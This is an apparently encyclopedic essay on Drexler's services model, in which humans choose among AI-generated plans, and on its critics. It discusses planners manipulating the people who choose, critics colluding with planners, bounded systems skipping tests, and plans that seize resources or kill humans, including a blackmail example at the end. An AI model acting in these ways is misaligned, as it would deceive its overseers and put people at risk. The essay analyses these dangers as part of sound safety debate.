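# Does choosing among AI-generated plans keep people safe? Drexler's services model and its critics

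## The question: does it help that a person picks the plan?

Choosing among AI-generated plans is a proposed way to use AI much more capable than people without letting it make the decisions. AI systems draw up plans, and a person reads them and picks one or rejects them all before anything is done. The engineer Eric Drexler has developed the idea in the most detail. Its best-known critics, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, doubt that it still protects anyone once the AI planner is far more capable than the person choosing. An early, simple version of the disagreement dates from 2012 and concerns a map program.

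### The 2012 exchange on tool AI

In 2012 the Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a small charity. It warned that a machine vastly more intelligent than people would, by default, remake the world to suit goals people do not share, and it hoped to work out in advance how to give such a machine compatible goals ("Friendly AI"). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, did not recommend the institute. He thought that switching on a supposedly friendly machine and letting it act freely would end in disaster more than nine times in ten, even if 100 of the world's ablest people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of machine.

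His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he does. The program scores many routes on things like distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result can change a setting and get another. The program isn't designed to maximize any quantity that tricking the driver would increase.

Karnofsky described such a tool and an agent as two-line programs that differ only in the second line. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause on the way, and which other actions also score well. Programmers can leave out the execution step wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allows this. For example, Watson,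 the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its top answers with their scores instead of answering aloud.

This example illustrates most of the terms used in the later debate. A route is a **plan**, a sequence of actions, or in other cases a design, meant to bring about a stated result. Searching the road network for candidate routes is **generation**. The driver's choice of one route, or refusal of all of them, is **selection**. The program provides a **service**, a bounded task done on request, which ends once the route is on the screen. An **agent**, in the sense that worries people, pursues an open-ended goal of its own. Karnofsky's two-line definition is looser, since it includes any program that executes its own best-scoring action. It would make a driverless taxi an agent, while *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019) counts driving as a service.

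The **capability gap** is how much more capable the system that makes the plans is than the person who judges them, in the plan's domain. The gap between Google Maps and a driver is already wide in route-finding. The driver copes because judging a route is much easier than finding one, and because a bad route usually wastes only twenty minutes.

Karnofsky distinguished his tool from an "Oracle", a question-answering machine that writers usually pictured as an agent with its own goals that people hoped to keep confined. He argued that a tool has no motives to contain. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but nobody should expect it to deceive people deliberately.

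Karnofsky expected three objections. The first was that advanced AI will come from a program rewriting its own code, and that such a program must become an agent. He doubted both claims and suggested that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. The second was that a planner needs data, and that gathering data is itself a way of acting in the world. His tool would take its data as given and, where more would help, show a recommendation to collect more, with reasons. The third, which people had already put to him, was that somebody will build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that even then, a programmer that reckless was unlikely to wait for a theory of friendliness, and that the sensible precaution is security against reckless people.

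Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, answered within a few months and addressed only the tool proposal. His main complaint was that it sounds safe because it is stated in English. "Show the user a plan" is simple to a person, but a programmer has to turn it into something like instructions to model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs will match the world after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. A program written that way is optimising the user's beliefs.

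Yudkowsky worked from a few lines of code that Karnofsky had sketched in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), the transcript of a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. The program turns the user's request into a scoring function U. For every possible action a, it predicts an outcome f(a, D) from a fixed body of data D, then reports the action with the highest score U(f(a, D)). Yudkowsky counted four steps that the sketch leaves unspecified: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, searching through the actions, and explaining the result.

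Even Google Maps does not check every route. Yudkowsky said he would start from A* search, a standard method that uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide which roads to examine next. If that ran too slowly, he would use a weighted version, which guarantees only a route within a known factor of the best one. Which good-enough route it returns then depends on the details of the algorithm. This hardly matters with roads. But for general problems of the form "figure out how to do X", he argued, the plan will reflect both the scoring function and the kinds of answer the search generates most easily, and the user cannot control the latter.

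He also did not believe that a planner better than humanity could run on a sped-up copy of the human brain's prediction method. By his account, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position of the Rubik's Cube takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. People do not find such solutions by unaided planning. Researchers had to study the structure of the puzzle and write new code, and he expected that a machine able to out-plan humanity would have to do similar original research.

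The explanations for plans troubled Yudkowsky as much. If a player asks why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, recommends a pawn move, the answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people cannot even verify that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. He supposed that after a dozen answers like these, users would require plans to be understandable. To show what might follow, he borrowed an example from a reader. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine answers that he will soon die of it and that nothing can prevent this. He takes his own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

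A program that scores the accuracy of the user's beliefs can produce that answer. If the programmers instead score how good the outcome is, false statements will rank highly whenever they lead the user to a good outcome. If they score the user's happiness, the highest-ranked explanation may be one that persuades him to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain. But Karnofsky had relied on the machine having no motive to deceive, and none of these failures requires such a motive.

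Karnofsky had also called tools the normal form of software. Yudkowsky thought he was noticing only the software that talks to people. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. Yudkowsky argued that human advice is usually too expensive or not useful enough to be worth waiting for. He also rejected the charge that the institute had been negligent in not discussing the idea of building AI as a tool, since it had not occurred to pioneers of the field such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky as the obvious answer.

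His last argument was for specialists. He thought building a safe planner would take much the same people and skills as building a safe agent, because the two machines would be more alike inside than outside. Specialists must also understand, he wrote, exactly what people gain by routing plans through a human. He had thought about that question a good deal and admitted that he had not got far in answering it precisely.

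In the comments, Karnofsky pointed out that ordinary software already represents the world in ways its users would not recognise, and that programmers keep finding useful ways to display the results. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is nowhere near as complex as a human brain. He thought a better comparison was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, which blended 107 algorithms and whose individual predictions would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that the people who built it had good interfaces for explaining its predictions and had used them to improve it.

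### Instrumental convergence

Yudkowsky's worry about powerful planners rests partly on **instrumental convergence**, the thesis that gaining resources and removing threats helps with almost any ambitious goal. For example, a full tank and an empty road help someone on a long drive wherever she is going, so a stranger could guess that she would like both without knowing her destination.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduced Yudkowsky's short statement of the thesis, in which a machine built to make paperclips could harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips. Drexler recalls Minsky making a similar point around 1990, that a machine could pursue even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess by turning every resource it could reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard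 form in 2014, listing five things that would be useful for a very wide range of goals: continued existence, protection of one's present goals against change, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Drexler accepts the thesis but argues that it applies only to systems whose goals concern the future. Google's translation program has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and would have none however intelligently it translated. When a task has a definite end, a system wastes effort by gathering resources or protecting itself, so developers who optimise for efficiency will tend to train that behaviour out. Drexler does expect similar behaviour across an economy full of AI services, as firms protect their software, improve their technology and acquire resources by selling things. He calls these tendencies tropisms, the word for the way plants turn toward light,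 and denies that they amount to a will.

Drexler's answer addresses only the planner. A plan for some enormous undertaking might include seizing resources and disabling opponents, even if the program that wrote it stopped running as soon as it finished. The critics' case depends on this claim that the danger is in the plan.

### The people and their positions

Most of the argument comes from four writers. Drexler, known earlier for his work on nanotechnology, published *Reframing Superintelligence* in 2019 and an essay in 2023 on "open agencies", his name for organisations in which AI systems and people have separate roles. After his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky published a long list in 2022 of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Rob Bensinger, his colleague at the institute, made the case about plans most explicitly in 2023. Paul Christiano, who once led work on AI alignment at OpenAI,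 described a slower failure in 2019, in which people choose by a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they actually want.

Drexler holds that very capable AI can come as many bounded services, without a single agent that has its own goals. Some systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and bounded systems carry out the chosen plan. He reasons that if AI systems can make excellent decisions, they can also suggest excellent options, and that people usually have time to consider options on matters of strategy. In the later essay, he assumes only that the systems usually do roughly what people intend, and relies on separate roles and small steps to make the remaining failures less catastrophic. He does not promise safety, since people may misuse such services and competition may favour appealing advice over sound advice. But the classic danger, one machine pursuing its own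 goals against everybody else, need not arise unless somebody is reckless enough to build such a machine.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger argue that a search powerful enough to find plans for things people cannot achieve themselves is very hard to aim. Most of what it might return would be disastrous if carried out, whether or not the system has anything like a wish. A person can refuse any plan but has no reliable way to tell which ones to refuse. So the hard part is building a planner that produces good plans, and calling it a tool does little to make that easier. Yudkowsky and Bensinger do not say that a person's approval is worthless, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he did not mean to deny every difference in safety between a tool and an agent.

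### Goals, danger and judgement

Arguments about tool AI often treat three questions as one: whether the system has goals of its own, whether its plans are dangerous, and whether a person can tell if they are. A map program with old data may send a driver toward a bridge that collapsed last winter. The program has no goals, but its plan is dangerous, and the driver can see the gap in daylight. Yudkowsky's cancer protein may be a good cure, but nobody can confirm that by reading its sequence. A system with goals of its own might give someone a harmless route to the airport because the trip doesn't affect those goals.

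Karnofsky argued mostly about goals, and inferred that users could take the displayed reasoning of a system without goals at face value. The example of the incurable patient concerns dangerous plans that arise without any motive, and the example of Deep Blue's tree of moves concerns judgement. An output is **checkable** if the judge can establish its safety or correctness without trusting its maker. For example, a route is checkable in most of the ways that matter to a driver.

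How much a person's choice helps depends on how many of the possible plans are bad and how well the person can judge them. Suppose a share p of the plans a system could produce for some purpose would end in disaster, and it offers a person n of them, drawn independently. Someone who cannot tell good plans from bad, and picks one anyway, faces a probability p of disaster, however large n is. A perfect judge never picks a bad plan, and finds at least one good one with probability 1 − pⁿ. With ten plans, that probability is about 65% if p is 0.9, but only about 1% if p is 0.999, so she would nearly always have to reject them all. Drexler and his critics disagree about p for ambitious plans and about how close real people can come to perfect judgment.

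This calculation may not hold if a system's goals lead it to favour certain plans, because it can then influence which ten the person sees and how each is described. Someone who trusts the descriptions may do worse than if she had picked at random. Drexler's main safeguard against this is the **critic**, an AI system that looks for faults in plans made by other systems.

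## A factory planned and built by AI services: Drexler's proposal

In Drexler's scheme, critics work alongside planners, builders and monitors, much as the departments of a company do. In his essay on open agencies, he says this arrangement suits jobs that need many skills over a long time, such as building a factory, deploying a communication system or developing a drug. He contrasts these with driving a car or playing a board game, which one person does by making fast decisions and which a single AI system may do efficiently and harmlessly. He does not work through the factory example from start to finish, but his writings since 2019 describe the stages in enough detail to apply them to it.

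Suppose a company wants a factory that makes batteries for buses. It has a site beside a river, a fixed budget and three years.

### From a request to a shortlist

In the design service Drexler sketched in 2019, the work begins with a conversation. One component talks with clients in ordinary language and another turns their wishes into technical specifications, going back and forth until both sides are satisfied. Large language models, programs trained to predict text, soon made this step simpler. In the 2023 essay, the user types the goal into such a model as a request, called a prompt, which can include a budget, a rough sketch or an earlier plan to imitate.

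People keep control at this stage because they supply the goal each time. An agent with a goal of its own may resist anyone who tries to change it. A planning model that answers prompts has no such goal to protect, so the company can halve the budget or give up the river site by typing a new request. Clients also forget to mention things, and Drexler expected AI to help with that. A model trained on news, law, fiction and advice columns, which record an enormous number of human judgements about what is acceptable, could assume that the company does not want to poison the river, even if nobody mentions it. It could ask about doubtful cases and drop any design with predictably terrible side effects.

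The planners then produce many different proposals. In the 2019 version, software drafts a layout, simulates it, scores it against the requirements and tries again, saving useful designs in a library for later projects. By 2023 Drexler could point to models that give different answers when started from different random numbers. In both versions, people and critics discard most of the plans. He stresses this because the machine in the classic warnings forms one plan, possibly in secret, and starts carrying it out. One of 200 proposals for a battery factory doesn't commit anyone to building it.

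Discarding plans does not help, however, if nearly all 200 contain a flaw that nobody notices.

The planner might also slant its proposals. Suppose developers train it on results, and a rejected plan produces no result. Let v be how well the factory would turn out if the company adopted the plan, and q the probability that the company adopts it. The expected result is q × v, so the planner can improve its score by raising q, perhaps by playing down the risk of fire. In 2019 Drexler proposed that developers score only v, the result given that the client accepts. Persuading the company would then not improve the planner's score. He did not claim that the argument was new, and he noted that this scoring method offers no protection against a plan that satisfies the request in some perverse way. Protection against such plans depends on how good the options are and how well someone has assessed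 them.

The remedy does not fully prevent even manipulation, because the value of v can depend on what the company believes while it is building. If knowing about the fire risk would make managers build more slowly, a planner scored on v alone still gains by leaving that risk out.

The critics are meant to catch such omissions. One might check the chemistry of the battery coating while another checks whether the town would allow the wastewater pipe. Engineering firms already do something similar when they compare rival bids or pay outsiders to look for flaws in a design. Drexler wants the critics to differ in training and knowledge, partly because he thinks this would make it hard for them to collude with the planners.

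AI critics and people can examine a plan only if it is written out. A single agent that both plans and acts may never write its plan out. In an open agency, one system makes the plan and others carry it out, so the plan must be in a form the others can use. Drexler lists this as a gain in transparency and suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. But he says only, in a note, that plan descriptions "(with caveats) may also be interpretable by humans".

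A company may be unable to judge a plan even when nothing in it is hidden. Any manager can follow the battery factory's site plan and budget, but the same proposal might include 40,000 exact settings for the coating machines. Managers could inspect every setting, but none could say what the settings would do together. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty with the example of Deep Blue's tree of moves.

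### The directors choose

The company's directors now receive a shortlist rather than one best plan, because Drexler thinks people care about several things at once and cannot reliably reduce them to a single score. He would compare plans by the Pareto criterion, which removes a plan only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The directors might see a cheap factory and a cleaner one that costs a fifth more, and it would be their job to decide how much the river is worth to them.

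A rival company could skip this step and let its AI decide. In 2019 Drexler argued that the company would gain little, because speed matters mostly in what he called tactical decisions. A missile-defence system or a trading program that waits for a person will lose. Strategic decisions are slower, and their quality matters more than their speed. Even a strategy that calls for fast action can take years to write. His example was American nuclear strategy, which provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike but which officials have revised over decades. He also thought that senior people would want to keep their authority. Handing over higher-level decisions brings more risk and less benefit, so they would probably give up that authority only if someone more powerful forced them out.

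This is a good argument that people can keep the choice without falling behind competitors, since a company would not lose the market for bus batteries by spending a week on a site plan. But it does not establish that the choice protects them. Drexler himself imagines a decision maker who is short of time, scans a menu of "presumably excellent options" and makes a quick gut choice. That person relies almost entirely on whoever put the menu together, and is unlikely to catch a disastrous option that the planners and critics have let through.

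### Building in steps

Once the directors have chosen a plan, it is divided into jobs. One system orders steel, another schedules the building crews, and another programs the machines. Each has a budget, a deadline and someone to report to. Drexler wants the work done in small steps so that people can look at the results of each before committing to the next.

Drexler relies here on his answer to instrumental convergence, which is that a system that must have the foundations finished by March gains nothing by taking over a bank. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his essay from around the turn of 2026, makes the stronger claim that for such tasks, optimisation means using as few resources as possible. A commenter on the LessWrong guide *How and why to read Drexler on AI* called that line "flatly false" and gave the example of a salesman who wants to sell as many goods as he can.

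Drexler is right about jobs with a fixed result. If the foundations must be a certain size, the better builder uses less concrete and less time. The salesman's job has no fixed result, and companies give out many jobs like his. Drexler himself described one in 2019, in which a learning system with internet access is told to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It might bet on a fall in some share price and then crash a power grid. So his safeguard works only while people keep assigning jobs with a fixed result, such as "build the factory for this sum by this date" rather than "run the factory as profitably as possible".

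A system with a bounded job can still misbehave in smaller ways. If it has a deadline in March and almost no money left, it has a reason to skip the tests on the concrete. Drexler therefore separates monitoring from construction, so that other systems inspect the work and report to people, who can then revise the plan. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* applies this to corrigibility, the problem of building a machine that lets people correct it. Drexler writes that the problem does not arise "when plans include plans for revising plans".

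That seems reasonable for most of a factory. If an inspector finds weak concrete on a Friday, work can stop, and the building will be in much the same state on Monday. This approach helps less with a step nobody can reverse, such as releasing an organism into the river to clean up the waste. People have to judge that step correctly beforehand.

### A drug instead of a factory

Drexler's most detailed example is about medicine. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Bensinger, had written about a superintelligent system whose task is to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction would not stop the system from stealing resources, covering the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on.

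Drexler answered that cancer research consists of many tasks. Some people develop techniques, run experiments or model the biology. Others compare competing proposals and decide which to fund. Physicians and patients choose treatments, while regulators and legislatures set limits on all of it. AI systems could quickly take over the technical and managerial work piece by piece, without anyone ordering one system to cure cancer by whatever means it can find. Law and professional ethics already require people to oversee clinical treatment and experiments on living subjects. He suggested that AI could improve that oversight by describing research proposals in terms of their effects on people.

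For a new cancer drug, the system that proposes a molecule does not also recruit the patients or decide when the trial has succeeded. A kidnapping would need the cooperation of systems and people whose job is to prevent it. Soares's example is much less convincing if researchers keep the work divided.

Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating all of biomedical research, or even all cancer research, as a single task for one generic system to learn. He wrote that just before general-purpose language models became central to the field. One such model can summarise the literature, write the analysis software and draft the trial protocol. Researchers no longer need to divide this work among separate systems, so they will do so only if they choose to.

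### What Drexler changed

In the 2019 report, Drexler was mainly arguing against a picture of the future in which a single machine improves itself until it surpasses humanity. He argued that AI research is a collection of tasks, and that AI could automate them one after another and speed up progress enormously without any system rewriting itself. The result would be "comprehensive AI services", a range of services that includes creating new ones. Since these could do anything a self-improving agent could do for its owners, he saw little reason to want the agent.

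Drexler thought someone would probably build a dangerous agent unless others actively prevented it, and that advanced services would make building one easier. He acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, but he hoped the services would come first. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) treated this order as the most important part of the proposal, because people would already have superintelligent help in noticing a rogue agent and planning how to stop it by the time somebody built one.

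By 2023 a single language model could do many kinds of work, and Drexler's proposal came to focus more on how people organise AI. He now wrote that the roles in an open agency don't determine what kind of system fills them. The planner, the critics and the builders could all be very large models with the same abilities, and people would give each one a different job and different permissions. In the factory, a critic that knows less than the planner about battery chemistry will miss faults that an equally able critic would find.

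In that essay, he thought that agents built directly from language models might be a poor starting point for safe AI, because the models can play almost any character and some had already threatened people they took for enemies or talked of conquering the world. He also wrote that people would have to make it impossible for dangerous agents to succeed, and that this might require more cooperation than people can manage.

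*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which draws together 27 articles written over two years, describes the same cycle of proposing, choosing, acting and revising. Drexler now compares it to spaceflight, where people have reached the Moon even though no single person understands everything about a spacecraft and no single agent controls the whole project. He is also more confident, writing that the pattern "scales freely" to superintelligent ability in every role and that the structure can produce trustworthy results even if individual components are unreliable. Much of the essay is about what governments could do with the enormous productive capacity that would follow. The body of the essay does not repeat the caveat about whether people can read the plans.

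The comparison with spaceflight is weaker than it looks. The engineers who reviewed a rocket's fuel pump knew about as much as those who designed it, and the managers above them could understand explanations from either group. AI critics might likewise know about as much as AI planners. But if the planners were far beyond the battery company's directors, the directors could not understand the explanations they were given, and would be more like passengers choosing between two spacecraft on the engineers' advice.

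### Soares's objection

Soares discussed the services model in a 2022 review of other people's plans for making AI safe. He expected that splitting AI into services would either lose whatever makes intelligence powerful, leaving the services too weak to matter, or leave one service with enough general intelligence that the whole problem of controlling it would remain. He thought the plan was an attempt to avoid that problem by having people and narrow services carry out a **pivotal act**, Yudkowsky's term for an action large enough to stop others from building AI that would destroy the world.

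A planner that knows only about factory layouts can't design a battery much better than today's. Inventing such a battery requires a broad understanding of chemistry, manufacturing and probably much else, and calling a system with that understanding a "planner" does not make it easier to control.

Drexler answered that Soares had confused the services model with a separate argument about collusion. In that argument, Drexler sets no limit on how intelligent the systems are and claims only that conspiracies among them would be fragile under conditions that are natural to set up. Services therefore need not be weak, and Drexler accepts that a single role may be filled by a system as intelligent as anyone can build. His safeguard is that nobody has to trust that system, because it has rivals, critics and no authority to act.

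David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, had proposed his own open agency and gave a different answer. He agreed that the engineering compartment would contain enough artificial general intelligence to cause concern. He would use formal specifications and mathematical checking to aim it at the right objective. He also did not mind being accused of avoiding the central problem, if that problem is building a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. He called his plan a compromise for a world with little time and not enough theory.

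Another participant in the discussion thought the central problem was smaller and harder to avoid. In this view, a system that achieves something impressive has to gain understanding that people lack, without killing them. Dalrymple thought that little new science would be needed and that the large effects would come from faster engineering. In either case, the battery factory's directors would have something they did not work out themselves.

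Soares's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that dividing the work makes the planner itself safe, which Drexler doesn't claim. It is weaker against the claim that dividing the work limits the damage a bad planner can do, especially if the critics find the faults and the directors can understand them. If a critic reports that the new battery will leak poison after ten years and the planner reports that it won't, the directors have to choose between two systems that are both better at chemistry than they are. They could order a test if it could settle the question before the factory opens.

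### Has AI become more like services?

The 2019 report was also partly a forecast. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch, reviewed it in 2023 and thought it had missed foundation models, large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. He had taken the report to describe an economy in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task. He was forgiving about this because the report came out shortly before OpenAI's GPT-2, an early general language model. He did not think the core of Drexler's model was necessarily wrong, and he credited Drexler with foreseeing millions of AIs rather than one huge unified system.

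Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, objected that the millions of copies of ChatGPT are identical, with the same memories and, apart from what users put in their prompts, the same values. Drexler had described a world of modular services that people combine like products and software, but Kokotajlo said the field had instead produced "three big labs with three big foundation models". He thought companies were selling chatbots as a service for business reasons and would soon give them more independence. He thought Yudkowsky's 2017 story, in which a single system inside a single laboratory slips out of control, was a better prediction than Drexler's.

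Barnett replied that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, answered requests and did not plot with its copies or pursue long-term goals, which made it just the kind of bounded service Drexler had described. He also thought specialisation could return, since human assistants can do many kinds of work and the labour market still divides them into jobs. Kokotajlo offered to bet on the question and revisit it in two years.

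Barnett and Kokotajlo were partly talking about different things. Barnett meant how the systems behave in use, where each copy did a small job for somebody and stopped. Kokotajlo meant what the systems are made of and who makes them, and a few laboratories dominated the supply of models.

Drexler reviewed his report in the same year and conceded that one general technology was providing many of the services for which he had imagined specialised systems. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be much more complicated to build than a collection of services, and he now thought general agents might be easier to achieve than he had expected. But he also found support for his view in how people used the models. People adapted them to particular tasks through extra training and prompts, so general ability made narrow roles easier to fill.

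Another reader saw more serious damage. He read the services model as having two sources of safety. People would reduce their oversight of each part of the economy only as they came to trust it, and the economy would already be so sophisticated that a rogue general system would find little advantage left to exploit. He thought a world of foundation models probably undermines both, though it might be possible to recover them. If it does undermine them, the hope that Slate Star Codex found in the report is in doubt, because it requires strong services to be in place before strong agents appear.

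By 2026 Kokotajlo's two years had passed, and each side could claim part of the result. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler counts the spread of systems with many components as evidence for his view, along with the growing attention to "orchestration", the work of coordinating them. He regards most "agentic" products as ways of organising tasks and does not think they pursue independent goals. He had already written in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in June 2025 that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". Kokotajlo was right that companies would sell general models as agents, and programmers now hand them long jobs and approve the results. Even a sympathetic guide, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, notes that Drexler says little about some questions, including when people would want agents and what follows if only a few firms can afford the largest models.

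A company can set up a planner, ten critics and a monitor in an afternoon by giving different instructions to copies of one model. This gives it the separate roles that Drexler recommends, but the copies all had the same training. If the planner wrongly classes a coating as harmless, the ten critics may well make the same mistake. The company can get a more independent opinion by buying a critic from another developer, but it can do this only a few times because there are only a few leading developers.

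## A working plan picked at random: the argument that the danger is in the plan

A critic from another developer is useful only if some of the plans in front of the directors are sound. Rob Bensinger argues that when a goal is far enough beyond human ability, almost every plan that would achieve it would also kill everyone. If he is right, good critics would nearly always have to reject the whole shortlist.

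Bensinger made the argument in April 2023 in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines a collection of every plan that anyone could write down in some formal language. Someone removes all the plans that would fail to produce fast whole-brain emulation, meaning software that copies a human brain and runs quickly. She then draws one of the rest at random, with shorter plans more likely to come up, and presses a button that carries it out. She knows only that the plan will work. Bensinger thinks that pressing the button would very probably kill all humans.

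His reasoning has four premises:

1. Emulating a brain is so hard that a plan which succeeds will usually involve gaining a great deal of knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is more likely to succeed if it also includes steps that gather resources and remove threats.
3. People are both a resource and a threat. Their bodies, food, water and air have other uses, and they could build a rival AI that carries out a different plan.
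4. Current machine learning is on course to produce plans that are more like these random draws than like the plans of brilliant human beings.

Bensinger concludes from the premises about plans that the great majority of working plans would be deadly. The premise about machine learning, which connects this conclusion to real systems, is the weakest. He admits in a footnote that neither random draws nor brilliant humans are a particularly good approximation of machine learning. He adds that people feel safe with today's plans because the plans are weak or written by humans, and he expects neither reason to last.

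No AI in the story has a goal, and the plan might as well have been picked at random. That is why Bensinger places the danger in the task itself, not in something murky about agents or self-awareness. In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he explained that he puts it this way because people who think of a dangerous program as a lion will suppose that a cage is enough. But a dangerous sequence of actions is still dangerous when people carry it out, so having an AI recommend plans instead of executing them does not solve the problem.

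### Earlier versions of the argument

In September 2021 Yudkowsky defended much the same idea in a long written debate with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher. Ngo thought people might build systems that understand the world much better than humans do but have less tendency to act on it. Such systems would solve intellectual problems, he said, rather than achieve outcomes. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI affects the world, whatever the programmers call the task in their code. He also thought that the skills needed for hard intellectual work largely overlap with those needed to get one's way. He compared this to driving, where a system trained to drive red cars well can also drive blue ones, whether or not its developers want that.

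Ngo replied that evolution shaped people to survive and compete, and hardly at all to do science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that matches him at taking over the world. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true but thought Ngo was overestimating how separate the two abilities are.

He allowed one kind of exception. Suppose aliens promised to save the world in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. A system that had learned an enormous number of shallow patterns by practising on proofs might be enough, even if it never understood mathematics as deeply as people do. Yudkowsky was not sure this would work, and he did not think that helping people with AI safety research was the same kind of task.

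Two months later Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of their debate. The draft appears with their corrections in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Shah wrote that a system which only states plans would be an improvement, though not a big one, because "it is the plan itself that is risky". If the system made a plan for a goal slightly different from the one people meant, people who did not understand the plan could carry it out and die.

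Yudkowsky thought that even this conceded too much. He wrote that if a plan is strong enough to save the world when people carry it out, leaving the execution to them is no significant improvement. If the plan is too weak for that, he argued, the system is strategically equivalent to a rock.

Shah disagreed that a planner must be either lethal or useless. He pointed out that a plan can cause extinction only if it is complicated enough that the people carrying it out fail to notice where it leads. Leaving the execution to people therefore raises the level of intelligence an AI needs to cause extinction. He thought there was a fair chance that people could use AI to do something decisive before AI reached that level. He also thought that AI plans might aim at good enough goals without much special effort.

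Yudkowsky's position requires that no plan be both strong enough to matter and simple enough for people to follow, while Shah's requires only that some such plans exist and that people find them first. Neither established his claim in the exchange. Yudkowsky doubted that such plans exist because he thought plans that strong, such as instructions for building tiny machines atom by atom, would be far too long for anyone to check.

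*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) applies the argument to an oracle that only answers questions. In a lightly fictionalised conversation, a writer who signs as Raemon and the researcher John Wentworth imagine asking the oracle for a cure for cancer. Wentworth pictures a list of every possible plan, ranked by how likely each is to work. He says that most of the plans near the top involve gaining power, and that most ways of gaining power are hostile to what people value.

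This is because, he argues, it takes little information to describe a process that pursues a result and works around obstacles, and much more to describe human values, which are complicated. Wentworth thinks many people imagine that if they asked an oracle for 100 plans, about half would be reasonable. In his view, they underestimate how many possible plans there are and how few of them are any good.

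### The arithmetic of search

Yudkowsky had suggested a way to measure optimization in a 2008 post, "Measuring Optimization Power". One works out what share of all possible results are at least as good as the one a search reached, then counts how many times the full set must be halved to get down to that share. Each halving is one bit, so a result in the best eighth takes three bits.

Suppose that one sequence of actions in 2¹⁰⁰ (a 31-digit number) reaches some goal. A generator that finds a working sequence has narrowed the possibilities by 100 bits. If it finds eight and a person picks one, her choice narrows them by another three bits. Choosing among 100 plans would add less than seven bits, and she would need about a thousand trillion plans to add 50.

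Suppose that only one working plan in 2²⁰, or about a million, is safe. The chance that a random eight include a safe one is 1 in 131,072. She can refuse them all and ask for eight more. But if she needs a minute to read each plan, she should expect to read for about two years without sleep before reaching a safe one, and she would still have to recognise it. In the post, Raemon raises both difficulties with simply inspecting what the oracle suggests.

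These numbers measure how much a search narrows the possibilities, not how safe the result is. A program that finds the only clash-free school timetable among 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities has done 100 bits of narrowing, but the worst result is an inconvenient schedule for a teacher. A plan to burn down the school is far more dangerous and takes almost no search to find.

The person's three bits can also matter much more than they seem to. Refusing a single plan is a one-bit choice between two options, and it prevents all the harm the plan would have done. What matters is whether she has good grounds for refusing. But she can refuse only for herself, and Ngo told Shah that plenty of people would be willing to use AI in ways that could destroy the world.

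The calculation also assumes that she chooses once, at the end. Under Drexler's scheme of small steps, people choose at each step. If a project has 20 steps and people pick one of eight options at each, they supply 60 bits in all. That would be a large share of the steering, as long as they can judge the options.

Some projects are hard to divide in this way. A comment on the 2022 post points out that a full plan for a piece of research is usually too large to write down, because each step depends on the results of the last. Ten experiments with four possible results each already give more than a million branches. Unless it simply fails, an oracle has two ways around this. It can propose running another AI that decides what to do as results come in, in which case that AI has to be safe. Or it can ask to see each result and reply with only the next move, in which case the oracle itself has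 to be safe, since by default people will not understand its moves. The commenter allowed that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer without any of this.

Drexler's scheme is close to the version in which the oracle gives one move at a time, but it adds critics and people between the moves. They help to the extent that they can tell a bad move from a good one.

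### How hard does the goal have to be?

Ngo replied to the post about the oracle that its argument has the same form for every task. He replaced curing cancer with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster and writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since computers beat grandmasters without hurting anyone, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. He asked why curing cancer should be more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

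Several people answered that a chess program is safe because it searches only chess moves, but a planner that knows about the rest of the world might find easier ways to win. One imagined an oracle telling a player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster, who had an affair there, would recognize the threat and lose on purpose.

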